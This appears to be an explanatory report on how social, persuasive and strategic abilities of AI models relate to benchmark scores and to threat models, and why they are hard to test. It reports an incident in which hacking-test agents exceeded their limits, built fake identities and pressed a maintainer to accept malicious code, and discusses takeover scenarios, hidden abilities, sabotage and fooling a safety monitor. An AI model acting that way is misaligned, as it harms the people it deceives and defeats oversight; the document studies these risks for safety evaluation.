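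Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness. Newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, while an older model in a similar experiment was not. But newer models also differ in their post-training, and the *Science* results suggest that this could explain much of the improvement.

### Bargaining and social games

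Some studies find that negotiating skill is very closely linked to academic skill. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) combined several measures of how well models haggle over consumer goods into a score that correlated at 0.93 with MMLU and 0.87 with a mathematics test. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) also found that models with better benchmark scores generally got better prices, though the match was far from perfect.

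The results are more complicated across broader sets of games. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten models by their results in 22 games played against each other. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) used eight two-player games to test how well models learn. The table shows how closely the rankings in these games matched rankings on academic tests.

| Games | Compared with | Rank correlation |
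|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games, such as Werewolf (He and colleagues) | MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU | 0.81 |
| Simple repeated games, such as the prisoner's dilemma (He and colleagues) | MMLU-Pro | 0.56 |
| Economic games, such as bargaining and trading (He and colleagues) | MMLU-Pro | −0.05 |
| Keeping a secret word or place out of the conversation (He and colleagues) | MMLU-Pro and GPQA | 0.34 to 0.51 |
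| Two-player learning games (*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*) | Nine existing benchmarks | 0.66 at most |

Hidden-role games require a player to follow a long discussion and notice contradictions, so it makes sense that good reasoners win them. The ability to keep secrets correlated with scores on FANToM, a test of whether a model can track what each person in a conversation knows, at 0.85 and 0.91 in two games. These correlations were stronger than those with academic knowledge, which supports testing social understanding separately.

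Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones in individual games. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the worst overall, came first in three games, including one about smuggling goods past an inspector. In the bluffing games, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters came third, while one with 27 billion came last. A model's ability could also depend on which side it played. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage a team's missions, GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at playing for the team but only average as a spy.

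The near-zero correlation in economic games may reflect the models' default behavior more than their ability. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of bargaining offers that gave it less than half. A model that can solve hard mathematics problems can surely recognize an unequal split, so it was probably being agreeable, as GPT-5.2 may have been when it split profits evenly in the simulated supply chain. If so, a user could get much better bargaining from GPT-5-mini with a few lines of instructions, and its academic score would have been a better warning of what it could do than its bargaining record.

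Model rankings can change even between versions of the same task. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) found that GPT-4 did worst in one negotiation and GPT-4o mini in another, and questioned whether either negotiation could serve as a general test. Since rankings vary this much between negotiation games, it is hardly surprising that scores on any one game are only loosely related to exam scores.

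### Predicting strategy from strategy

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between a strategic test and a general one. It uses a program to generate the rules of new two-player card games with betting, so models can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. GPT-6 Astra came first, and newer and larger models generally did better, which is consistent with a general factor. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide in the eight hardest games as in the whole set.

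Shadarevian and colleagues then had models play six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The card-game ranking predicted the results better than a leaderboard of general capability did. This is good evidence that general scores partly miss a strategic ability, and that a separate test therefore has some value. It isn't evidence of skill at reading people, because reasoning about the opponent didn't yet help models in the card games. Models gained most of their advantage in games where the best move depended on what would happen later in the hand.

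The ranking also had some surprising ties. Claude Fable 5.1 only matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models, did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ties may not last, because the margins of error for the newest models are wide. Tests with simulated businesses have produced similar exceptions, such as Claude Fable 5.2's low place in the vending rankings.

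### Using exam scores as an alarm

A company couldn't use even a perfect correlation to determine when to worry. Adding 30 points to every negotiation score in the invented example would leave the correlation at 0.8, although all four models would have become much better negotiators. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that measures of capability have no natural units. For example, Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. A model that scored 160 would be better than GPT-5 at many things, but we couldn't tell from its score whether it could talk a bank employee into approving a transfer.

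To use an academic score as a warning threshold, a company would first have to test several models on people and find the score at which the models began to outperform, for example, professional fundraisers. It would have to repeat this work whenever it changed its training methods. A threshold based on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would have been wrong for the spring 2025 version, which was 3.5 points more persuasive at the same scale.

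Developers now put much of their training effort into mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and this could weaken the link between academic skill and social and strategic abilities. Krakauer reports that the first component's share of the variance on a set of four tests fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the 64% figure rests on four models, and Zhu found a very strong general factor in a leaderboard's scores from July 2026, although the spread of release dates may account for part of it. Academic and technical scores evidently still rise together. He and colleagues suspect that current training improves general reasoning more than strategic play in bargaining and bluffing, in which case exam scores would overstate those strategic abilities.

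The opposite error would be more dangerous. A computer can also check the result of a game with a clear winner, and He and colleagues suggest using such results as rewards in training. A company that wanted a better sales agent could train it on millions of negotiations, and its bargaining might improve enormously while its physics stayed the same. A warning system based on exam scores would not detect that improvement.

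Too few models have taken both kinds of test to settle how strong the link is. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, even without social tests. The correlation of −0.05 in economic games comes from ten models, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't add models. The *Science* experiments had 76,977 participants, which made each model's persuasion score fairly precise, but they provided fewer than 20 data points for a correlation across models.

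## Do the main threat models depend on social and strategic abilities?

Exam scores that miss a jump in persuasiveness are a serious problem only if persuasiveness could bring a model much closer to causing severe harm. This is clearly the case for mass manipulation but mostly not for biological weapons. Coups and AI takeover are harder to judge because researchers disagree about whether an AI with excellent technical skills would still need people's cooperation.

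The table gives a rough breakdown, since each threat model covers many different scenarios.

| Threat model | Technical skill | Influence over people | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Designing, making and spreading a pathogen | Finding helpers and suppliers | Little, beyond keeping a long project going |
| Large cyberattack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Optional, since tricking staff is only one way in | Responding to defenders |
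| Mass manipulation | Producing and distributing messages | The harm itself | Timing, and answering opponents |
| Coup by a small group using AI | Running weapons, surveillance and administration | Winning over officers and officials, or replacing them | A great deal |
| Runaway AI research | Nearly everything | Keeping funding and permission | Choosing what to work on |
| AI takeover | A great deal | Disputed | A great deal |

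### Complements and substitutes

To see why the disagreement matters, suppose an AI has an illustrative 0.9 chance of succeeding at the technical part of a plan and a 0.1 chance of succeeding at the social part, and that the two are independent.

If the plan requires both technical and social ability, the two are complements, and the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Raising the social figure from 0.1 to 0.5 makes success five times as likely, at 0.45. If either ability is enough, they are substitutes. The plan then fails only if both attempts fail, so its chance of success is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.91. Raising the social figure to 0.5 increases this only to 0.95.

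The result also depends on how good the AI is at the technical part.

| | Technical chance 0.9 | Technical chance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both required, social chance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.09 to 0.45 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Either suffices, social chance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.19 to 0.55 |

If *t* is the chance of technical success, each percentage point added to the chance of social success raises the plan's overall chance by *t* points when it requires both abilities (complements) and by 1 − *t* points when either is enough (substitutes). The two gains are equal at *t* = 0.5, but at *t* = 0.9 the gain for complements is nine times as large. Technical skill has improved very quickly, so whether the abilities are complements or substitutes matters more for what evaluators should do than it did a few years ago.

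Someone who is unsure can average the two cases. If there is a 20% chance that the abilities are complements, the same social improvement raises the overall chance of success from about 0.75 to 0.85, and over two thirds of that increase comes from the case where they are complements. So someone who thinks persuasion is probably unnecessary could still have a good reason to test for it.

A plan's social step can also be easy. If a polite email is enough, that step has about a 0.95 chance of success, and greater social skill could not raise the plan's overall chance above 0.9. Sometimes a human accomplice handles the social step, so the model's social ability hardly matters.

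### Biological misuse

Biological misuse requires very little social ability from the model. In the usual scenario, a human attacker wants to cause harm but lacks the knowledge or laboratory skill. The attacker might need to find helpers or deal with suppliers, but people do this without AI. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, trained scientists and thousands of followers, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s still failed.

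This supports the heavy emphasis on technical tests in biology. Strategy matters somewhat more than persuasion, because the work has many stages and a mistake in one stage can ruin the rest. But a pathogen doesn't react strategically to the attacker, so the work is closer to the long technical tasks that METR measures than to a contest with an opponent.

The same threat model depends much more on social ability when the attacker is an AI acting without a human partner. The AI could not do the physical work itself, so it would have to hire people, deceive them about what they were doing, or control an automated laboratory.

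### Cyberattacks, and a test that turned social

In hacking, technical and social abilities can mostly substitute for each other. An attacker can get into a company's network by exploiting a flaw in its login page or by tricking an employee into giving away a password. Some attackers get hired instead. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get jobs as IT workers in Western companies.

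A model that can break into a hardened browser, as GPT-6 Astra did, would gain little from better social skills against many targets. Those skills would help more against a system that has no known flaws or isn't connected to the internet. A large attack also takes strategy, since the defenders will respond once they notice it. OpenAI's top hacking threshold partly covers such planning.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking test in which some agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, with internet access switched on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one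 sustained effort by one agent, so the total overstates how widespread the behaviour was.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

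Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the intended limits. It then used social engineering instead of hacking. The mistake can't fully explain this behavior, because agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

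Once the agent had chosen this approach, however, it needed both technical and social ability. It had to write malicious code and get a person to accept it, and it failed at the second step. In most threat models, an attacker can choose among different routes to the same harm but must complete every step of the chosen route. An attacker therefore needs social ability only if every workable route includes a difficult social step.

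Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. This is very modest coalition building, because the agents already had the same goal and didn't have to persuade each other.

AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The set-up also differed from anything available to the public. The incident is good evidence that a model may turn to social methods in a technical task without being asked, but much weaker evidence that it is good at them, since the people it approached caught it. An ordinary hacking score would not show that the model tried social methods or that it was caught, because it records only whether the model solved the challenge.

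### Mass manipulation

Technical skill contributes to mass manipulation mainly by making messages easy to produce. AISI also mentions reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment, and of influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages. A campaign can do both with a model that is no more persuasive than an ordinary writer. But to change a country's politics, a campaign has to reach people who aren't looking for it and keep answering opponents for months, which takes strategy as much as persuasion.

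OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes most manipulation of this kind. Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that it could still be catastrophic without any takeover. If AI led people to believe false things, they would be worse at managing the arrival of superhuman AI. Manipulation could also entrench preferences that people would have given up after better reflection, which could make the future worse for a very long time.

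The first of these would increase other risks as well. A public that wrongly believed a dangerous model was safe would be less likely to demand precautions against a cyberattack or a takeover. But it's hard to estimate the size of such an effect or to trace it to AI, since governments have often misjudged new technologies without AI's influence.

People could also lose control without anyone manipulating them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that they no longer really control the outcome. A ministry could reach that point by using a model that was convenient and usually right. Better persuasion might speed this up, but it probably wouldn't be necessary.

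### Coups by people who control AI

Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They describe three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could secretly make widely used AI systems loyal to themselves. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at skills such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion.

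Someone with a loyal robot army would not need to persuade human soldiers. But commanders and legislators would first have to approve the army, so the need for influence may come earlier, when the decision looks like an ordinary purchase and fewer people are on their guard. A head of state with enough authority might not have to persuade anyone even then.

The threat from sole access to powerful AI depends more directly on social ability. Linch counts changing what people think others believe or will do as persuasion, and gives the example of generals who come to think all the other generals support a coup. Suppose each of ten generals would join only if they expected at least six of the others to. Nobody joins if all ten expect the coup to fail, but they all join if each hears and believes that the rest have joined, even though none has changed their opinion of the government.

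That sort of persuasion has to last only a few hours, so it could work even if most of its effect wore off within months, as happened in the persuasion experiments. It also relies more on strategy than on eloquence, because the plotters have to know which generals are waiting for which others to act.

A coup has human leaders, who may already be very good at politics. An AI could contribute labour, planning and weapons while they did the persuading. The AI's own persuasiveness would matter less than if it acted alone, unless the plotters were engineers or executives with few allies in the army.

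### Runaway AI research

Research is the most technical threat model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. The work consists of having ideas, writing code and running experiments. People have to keep supplying chips and money, but AI companies are keen to do that without a model persuading them.

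Faster research could bring much better medicine and great wealth. It wouldn't be a catastrophe in itself, but it is dangerous partly because it could produce the other abilities, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an AI as having one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, which is far more than the skill needed to beat champion debaters.

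Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, and may acquire any superpowers it lacked. Next it prepares in secret, making a robust long-term plan and pretending to be nice. Finally it carries out the plan openly.

The first two phases are almost entirely technical, while the third is almost entirely social and strategic. So the scenario requires strategy and deception, but the AI doesn't need to be capable of them at the start. In the arithmetic, the social chance depends on the technical one, because an AI with a high technical chance could raise its social chance later. If Bostrom is right, a test of AI research ability would give the earliest warning, and a test of persuasion given at the same time might be falsely reassuring.

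The process could also run the other way. A participant in the same *Superintelligence 8* discussion points out that an AI with superb social manipulation skills could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with plenty of money and ordinary social skill probably could too.

It's uncertain how easily research ability turns into social ability. A model can test a faster training method within hours, but it needs a year to find out whether it has become better at keeping an ally for a year. So far, the leading models' progress in mathematics and coding hasn't reliably made them better at bargaining or running a simulated shop. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts more generally that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He points out that elephants don't rule over mice, and suggests that a supercomputer might stand in the same relation to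 humans.

### The case that takeover depends on people

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, combines the research route with a social one. OpenBrain, a fictional company, automates its own research, and one of the resulting models develops goals that its makers didn't intend. Staff find evidence of this, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using the model. In the ending where the company keeps using it, a successor becomes a trusted adviser to executives and officials, who give it more and more authority. Once robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

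This scenario begins with research and ends with technical power, but the stage in between depends on people trusting the AI. If the officials had stopped trusting it before the robots were ready, the plan would probably have failed. Technical and social ability therefore complement each other as long as the AI needs people to build and run things.

Tadepalli argues that persuasion could matter early because an AI could convince people to act for it before it can act in the world on its own. An AI that seized control of every computer next year would still need workers to maintain power stations and make chips.

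Linch goes further, arguing in December 2026 that superhuman manipulation would be central to many of the most likely early paths to takeover. Linch assumes that models could become significantly more persuasive than the best humans, and are reasonably likely to do so soon. Such a model would be substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, though Linch doesn't imagine it using hypnosis or irresistible arguments. Linch ranks persuasion among the most important capabilities to worry about, and thinks many people working on AI safety treat it as one of many things to track.

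Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described a similar danger in a November lecture. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said an AI opposing a government could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If the government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or company abusing AI. This takes coalition building and strategy as well as persuasion. It works even if nobody comes to like the AI, because people who can't agree on what is happening may fail to act together.

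An AI may also need much less persuasive ability than Linch's superhuman standard. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as distrusting a longtime adviser after seeing evidence that the adviser was working against them. It says that probably no one could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, or would need to. A comment on that post adds that much of an AI's influence might come from the trust it earns by being useful, and from its control over the information people see.

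That last point weakens the case for treating persuasion as a special ability. In Anthropic's experiment with data analysts, an agent with no unusual talent for persuasion won most of the decisions because people were already relying on it. If takeover depends on that kind of trust, the risk comes from the model's position as much as its skill, and a model with mediocre persuasion scores could be dangerous in a job where people rely on it. Leaders have always had bad advisers, but those advisers usually have rivals who can object, so the danger grows if the rivals consult the same model.

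Researchers disagree about which social routes to harm matter most. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, a paper from the research group FAR.AI, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios by risk. In each scenario, an AI persuades someone at an AI company to weaken the controls on it. Almost every scenario received every rank from most to least risky.

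### The case that technical power would suffice

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable AI would have routes to power in which persuasion plays no important part. It could hack into computers and steal money. It could automate research until it had weapons that nobody could defend against. It could also take control of power grids, data centres or robot factories, and then force people to comply. (Linch's definition of persuasion excludes unskilled coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun at someone.)

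TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a scenario that relies on social engineering and long-term planning, and presents it as one of many ways a takeover might happen. If there are many, blocking those that rely on persuasion would leave the others open. This is the substitutes case, in which better social ability only slightly raises the chance that a takeover succeeds.

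*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by a wide variety of paths. Without this assumption, an AI's decision about whether to seek power becomes much more complicated. A weaker AI might have only one or two realistic routes, each with a step it could easily fail. People who disagree about how much persuasion matters may therefore be imagining AIs of different strengths, since a more powerful AI needs less help from others.

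Some arguments for taking persuasion seriously fit the substitutes case. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that today's political systems are unlikely to withstand superintelligence, even without faster paths to power such as research into tiny self-replicating machines. This suggests that persuasion might be enough by itself. It doesn't show that an AI with the faster paths would also need persuasion, so it gives little reason to think that improving social ability would greatly increase the total risk.

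Many of the technical routes seem not to need people's help only because they leave out what happens afterwards. An AI that shut down the power grid could do enormous damage, but it would also cut off its own electricity, and the crews needed to repair the grid might refuse. Hacking is therefore a convincing way for an AI to cause a catastrophe, but less so for it to stay in control afterwards. This objection is weaker once robots can do the repairs, or if the AI doesn't mind being destroyed along with its victims.

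Lists of dangerous abilities often include persuasion, but they don't establish whether a loss of control would require it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists persuasion with cyberattacks, AI research and autonomous planning among the abilities that could undermine human control, and says that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also includes persuasion among the properties it collects from published threat models, and describes it as useful for achieving various goals. The abilities on such a list could all be necessary, or they could be alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree about which combination of abilities, and what level of each, a loss of control would require.

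*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, comes closer to taking a position. It describes an AI's influence over a person as "a weak link or a critical juncture" in other risks, including the theft of a model's weights. If that is right, the abilities are complements more often than the technical accounts suggest. But a weak link is easy to get past, so modest persuasive ability may be enough, and further improvement would then add little.

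### Which comes first?

Much of the disagreement is about timing. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guesses that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. Evolution has presumably been improving human persuasion for as long as people have competed for mates and allies, but our ancestors didn't need to prove theorems. The guess is tentative because language models are already somewhat persuasive. The part about mathematics and programming looks right so far, given how quickly models have improved at tasks with checkable answers.

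After METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, Linch also came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research, and now leans towards giving a pause in AI development higher priority. This is a substantial concession, because the argument about early routes is strongest if AI systems become highly persuasive while they still need people for nearly everything. An AI that could already do all its own research might be able to improve its social skills or invent ways to manage without them.

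However, an AI with extraordinary technical skill would still depend on people for a while to approve projects, do the construction and leave the power on. Automated research takes place on computers, but new chip factories, laboratories and robots take time to build even with excellent designs. If this period lasts for years, social and strategic ability could decide whether a takeover succeeds. If AI-designed robots shorten it to a few weeks, the AI might need little more than to avoid opposition until they are built.

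## Why are these abilities hard to test, and what would better tests look like?

Even a company that takes these threat models seriously would struggle to find out how close its model is to posing such threats. A hacking test has the same target for every model and a successful attack hurts nobody, whereas a test of social or strategic ability usually needs human participants, who vary, expect to be paid and can be harmed. Most of the obstacles to testing come from these differences. The obstacles also affect company policy, since OpenAI tracks only risks that it thinks it can measure.

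### No answer key

There is no single correct thing to say to a nervous engineer, because people differ in what persuades them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on subjects such as universal basic income and rated how convincing they were. Some people gave the top rank to a comment that others ranked last.

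Marking persuasion tests with a language model is quicker than using people, but seems unreliable. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with posts from r/ChangeMyView, where people mark the replies that changed their view. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and asked eight models about each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also agreed with each other much more than with people, so a majority vote among several models wouldn't help much.

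### Rankings that go in circles

A score in a contest depends on the opponent. Suppose three poker players play one another. Ann bluffs constantly and beats Ben, who folds too easily. Cat calls every bluff, so she beats Ann. But Cat also calls Ben's bets, which he makes only on strong hands, so Ben beats Cat.

Elo ratings, a common way to rank players, give each player a single number, R. The chance that player i beats player j is 1/(1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. If Ann beats Ben, Ben beats Cat and Cat beats Ann, each in 60% of their games, all three end up with the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match in each pairing. Elo can't represent such a loop, as *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) notes, and *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports loops among language models playing board games.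 Loops also appear when a model does the marking, and according to *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A makes rankings unstable.

Even without loops, a single rating can hide differences in the ability that matters. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle rank models across ten games in Game Arena. In an early version of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Opus won their board games except chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 to 82 and did better in bargaining. An evaluator worried about bargaining would be wrong to treat the two models as equals.

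### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed depends mostly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. To compare two equal groups, the number in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the difference to be detected. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of that size. Opinions on a 100-point scale might have a standard deviation of 25. Detecting a 5-point shift then takes 2 × 7.84 × 625/25 = 392 people per group, and detecting a 1-point shift takes 9,800. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people. A company that wanted to notice an increase of 3.5 points, the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* experiments, would need 800 people per group.

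Paying ordinary participants is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. At £12 an hour for 20 minutes, two groups of 392 people cost about £3,100, and two groups of 9,800 cost about £78,000. A set of 1,000 exam questions is much cheaper. If a model writes 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer at an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the set costs $100. The company can also rerun it overnight for every new version, while the human study needs new participants each time.

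Costs rise quickly because results from one setting don't carry over to another. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in three subject areas and found that results in one were not a good guide to results in the others. Their nine studies had an average of about 374 people per condition, close to the 392 in the example. Detecting a 1-point shift in all nine studies, with three conditions each, would have required about 265,000 people and over £1 million in pay.

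Lack of time often hinders research with people more than lack of money does. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from doing such research. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. In interviews, researchers also described delays for ethics approval and scammers who posed as qualified participants. One had to abandon a neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Companies have more money than most of these researchers, but they release models more often than anyone can retest them on people.

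### What researchers may not do

The most realistic test of manipulation would have a model try to ruin someone, and no ethics board would approve it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ethically acceptable alternative, in which 233 participants discussed invented dilemmas with an AI agent. In the emotional dilemmas, 42.3% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option when the agent had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. The researchers screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, and told all participants the truth afterwards.

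These precautions are right, but they bias the results. People decide less carefully when nothing is at stake, which probably makes manipulation look easier than it is. Excluding vulnerable people makes it look harder, since a fraudster would target them. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out. Researchers can avoid both by experimenting on people without their knowledge, as the Zurich team did on Reddit, but the backlash against that study makes it a poor model for routine testing.

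### Weak attempts and wary models

A successful test shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only show that the evaluators didn't find the right way to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from hacking. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

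Finding the best prompt is much harder for social abilities. An evaluator can try 20 prompts on the exam questions above for $2,000, but testing 20 prompts on people, with 392 participants per prompt, takes 7,840 participants. Evaluators therefore tend to test only one or two prompts, and the best prompt for one model may be the worst for another, as GPT-5's results in political persuasion suggested.

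The model may also hold back. Barnett and Thiergart discuss training a model on good examples to force it to show its full ability. This might work for known software flaws, but it fails for superhuman abilities, such as manipulating people better than the best human con artist, because nobody has examples to train on. A model may also behave differently simply because it recognises the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with its vending machine. Persuasion experiments are probably easy to recognise, since they usually involve a stranger, a set topic and an instruction to change the stranger's mind.

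### Anthropic's four broader tests

It is also hard to combine separate scores into a judgment about danger. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (October 2024), the computer scientist David Duvenaud described how a team he worked with at Anthropic had tried to do this. The usual approach was to give a model narrow tasks, such as convincing someone to donate $20 to charity, and use the results to argue that the model was safe to release. Duvenaud said such tasks could be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up. A model can easily mislead a novice who trusts it and doesn't much care about the answer, but misleading an expert may be very hard. The team didn't know which of them a real attacker would have to fool.

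The team also had to decide which combinations of scores would be dangerous. A model might be worrying only if it had a certain level of hacking ability plus certain levels of planning and social engineering. Duvenaud said that combining the scores "became really a big mess" and that the team couldn't defend the resulting arguments. If each of these three skills had five levels, there would be 125 combinations, and the team would have to decide which of them could lead to a disaster.

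After months of work, the team built four tests of whole tasks instead. The tests measured whether a model could steer a person into a bad decision without arousing suspicion, slip sabotage into code while appearing to help, hide dangerous abilities, and let bad behaviour past while working as a safety monitor. In the first two, an overseer checked the model's work. The team compared the overseer's suspicion in these tests with suspicion of innocent behaviour, because people sometimes distrust a model that has done nothing wrong.

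These tests avoid the problem of adding up skills, because a model that succeeds must have combined them. The team then estimated what would happen over hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year and worked backwards to a threshold. At that scale, a convincing negative result is hard to get. If a model never succeeds in 300 trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. Over 300,000 interactions, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 3,000 successes.

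Duvenaud called the tests "toy" in an important sense and said the team still couldn't tell from them exactly where to set thresholds. In the decision test, models led people to worse decisions, but people also found them somewhat more suspicious. He also worried about missing what may be the hardest part of a real attack, waiting for the right moment, which an hour-long test can't measure.

### Proposals for better tests

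Researchers have proposed or tried several other approaches. None of them avoids all the obstacles.

| Test | What it would detect | What it would miss | Can it finish before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human uplift study | How much a model helps people influence others | Manipulation over months | Only if it starts months ahead |
| Contest with professionals | Whether a model beats experts at a given task | Skills the task doesn't require | Probably, if the experts' scores already exist |
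| Simulated people | Large differences between models or prompts | How real people would react | Yes |
| Tournament among agents | Whether a model outplays earlier models | Skill against people | Yes |
| Tests of component skills | A missing skill that every route to harm requires | Skills that better prompts or a helper could supply | Yes |
| Monitoring | Methods that people and models use in practice | Quiet manipulation, and copies run by others | No |

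### Uplift studies and contests

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends making uplift studies a standard part of safety testing, with at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is people's score with the model divided by their score without it. For example, participants might try to talk strangers into revealing a harmless code word. If they succeed with 4 of 100 strangers unaided and 12 of 100 with a model's help, the ratio is 3. If the model working alone succeeds with 11 of 100, the human adds very little.

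This design would measure how much a would-be fraudster gains from the model, which most persuasion experiments don't do. But Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of this general kind, all on biology, chemistry or hacking. Some had only eight or ten people per group.

Groups that small can make the ratio very misleading. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an unaided score of zero as an infinite uplift that deserves the highest scrutiny. Yet if 10% of people could do the task unaided, a group of eight would still have a 43% chance of containing no successes, and a single success in the other group would then count as infinite uplift. They recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the earlier example, this raises the number per group from 392 to about 650. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues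 that laboratory studies are unlikely ever to be large enough for conventional statistics, and proposes combining the numbers with observations of what participants did. Large studies of persuasion are easier to run, because it is much easier to recruit people to chat online than to work in a laboratory.

An uplift study can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using data from older models, and running new human trials as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. This may work well for biology, but a persuasion forecast based on academic scores could easily have missed the jump between the two versions of GPT-4o. Such a forecast would need to include results from social tests, which are lacking.

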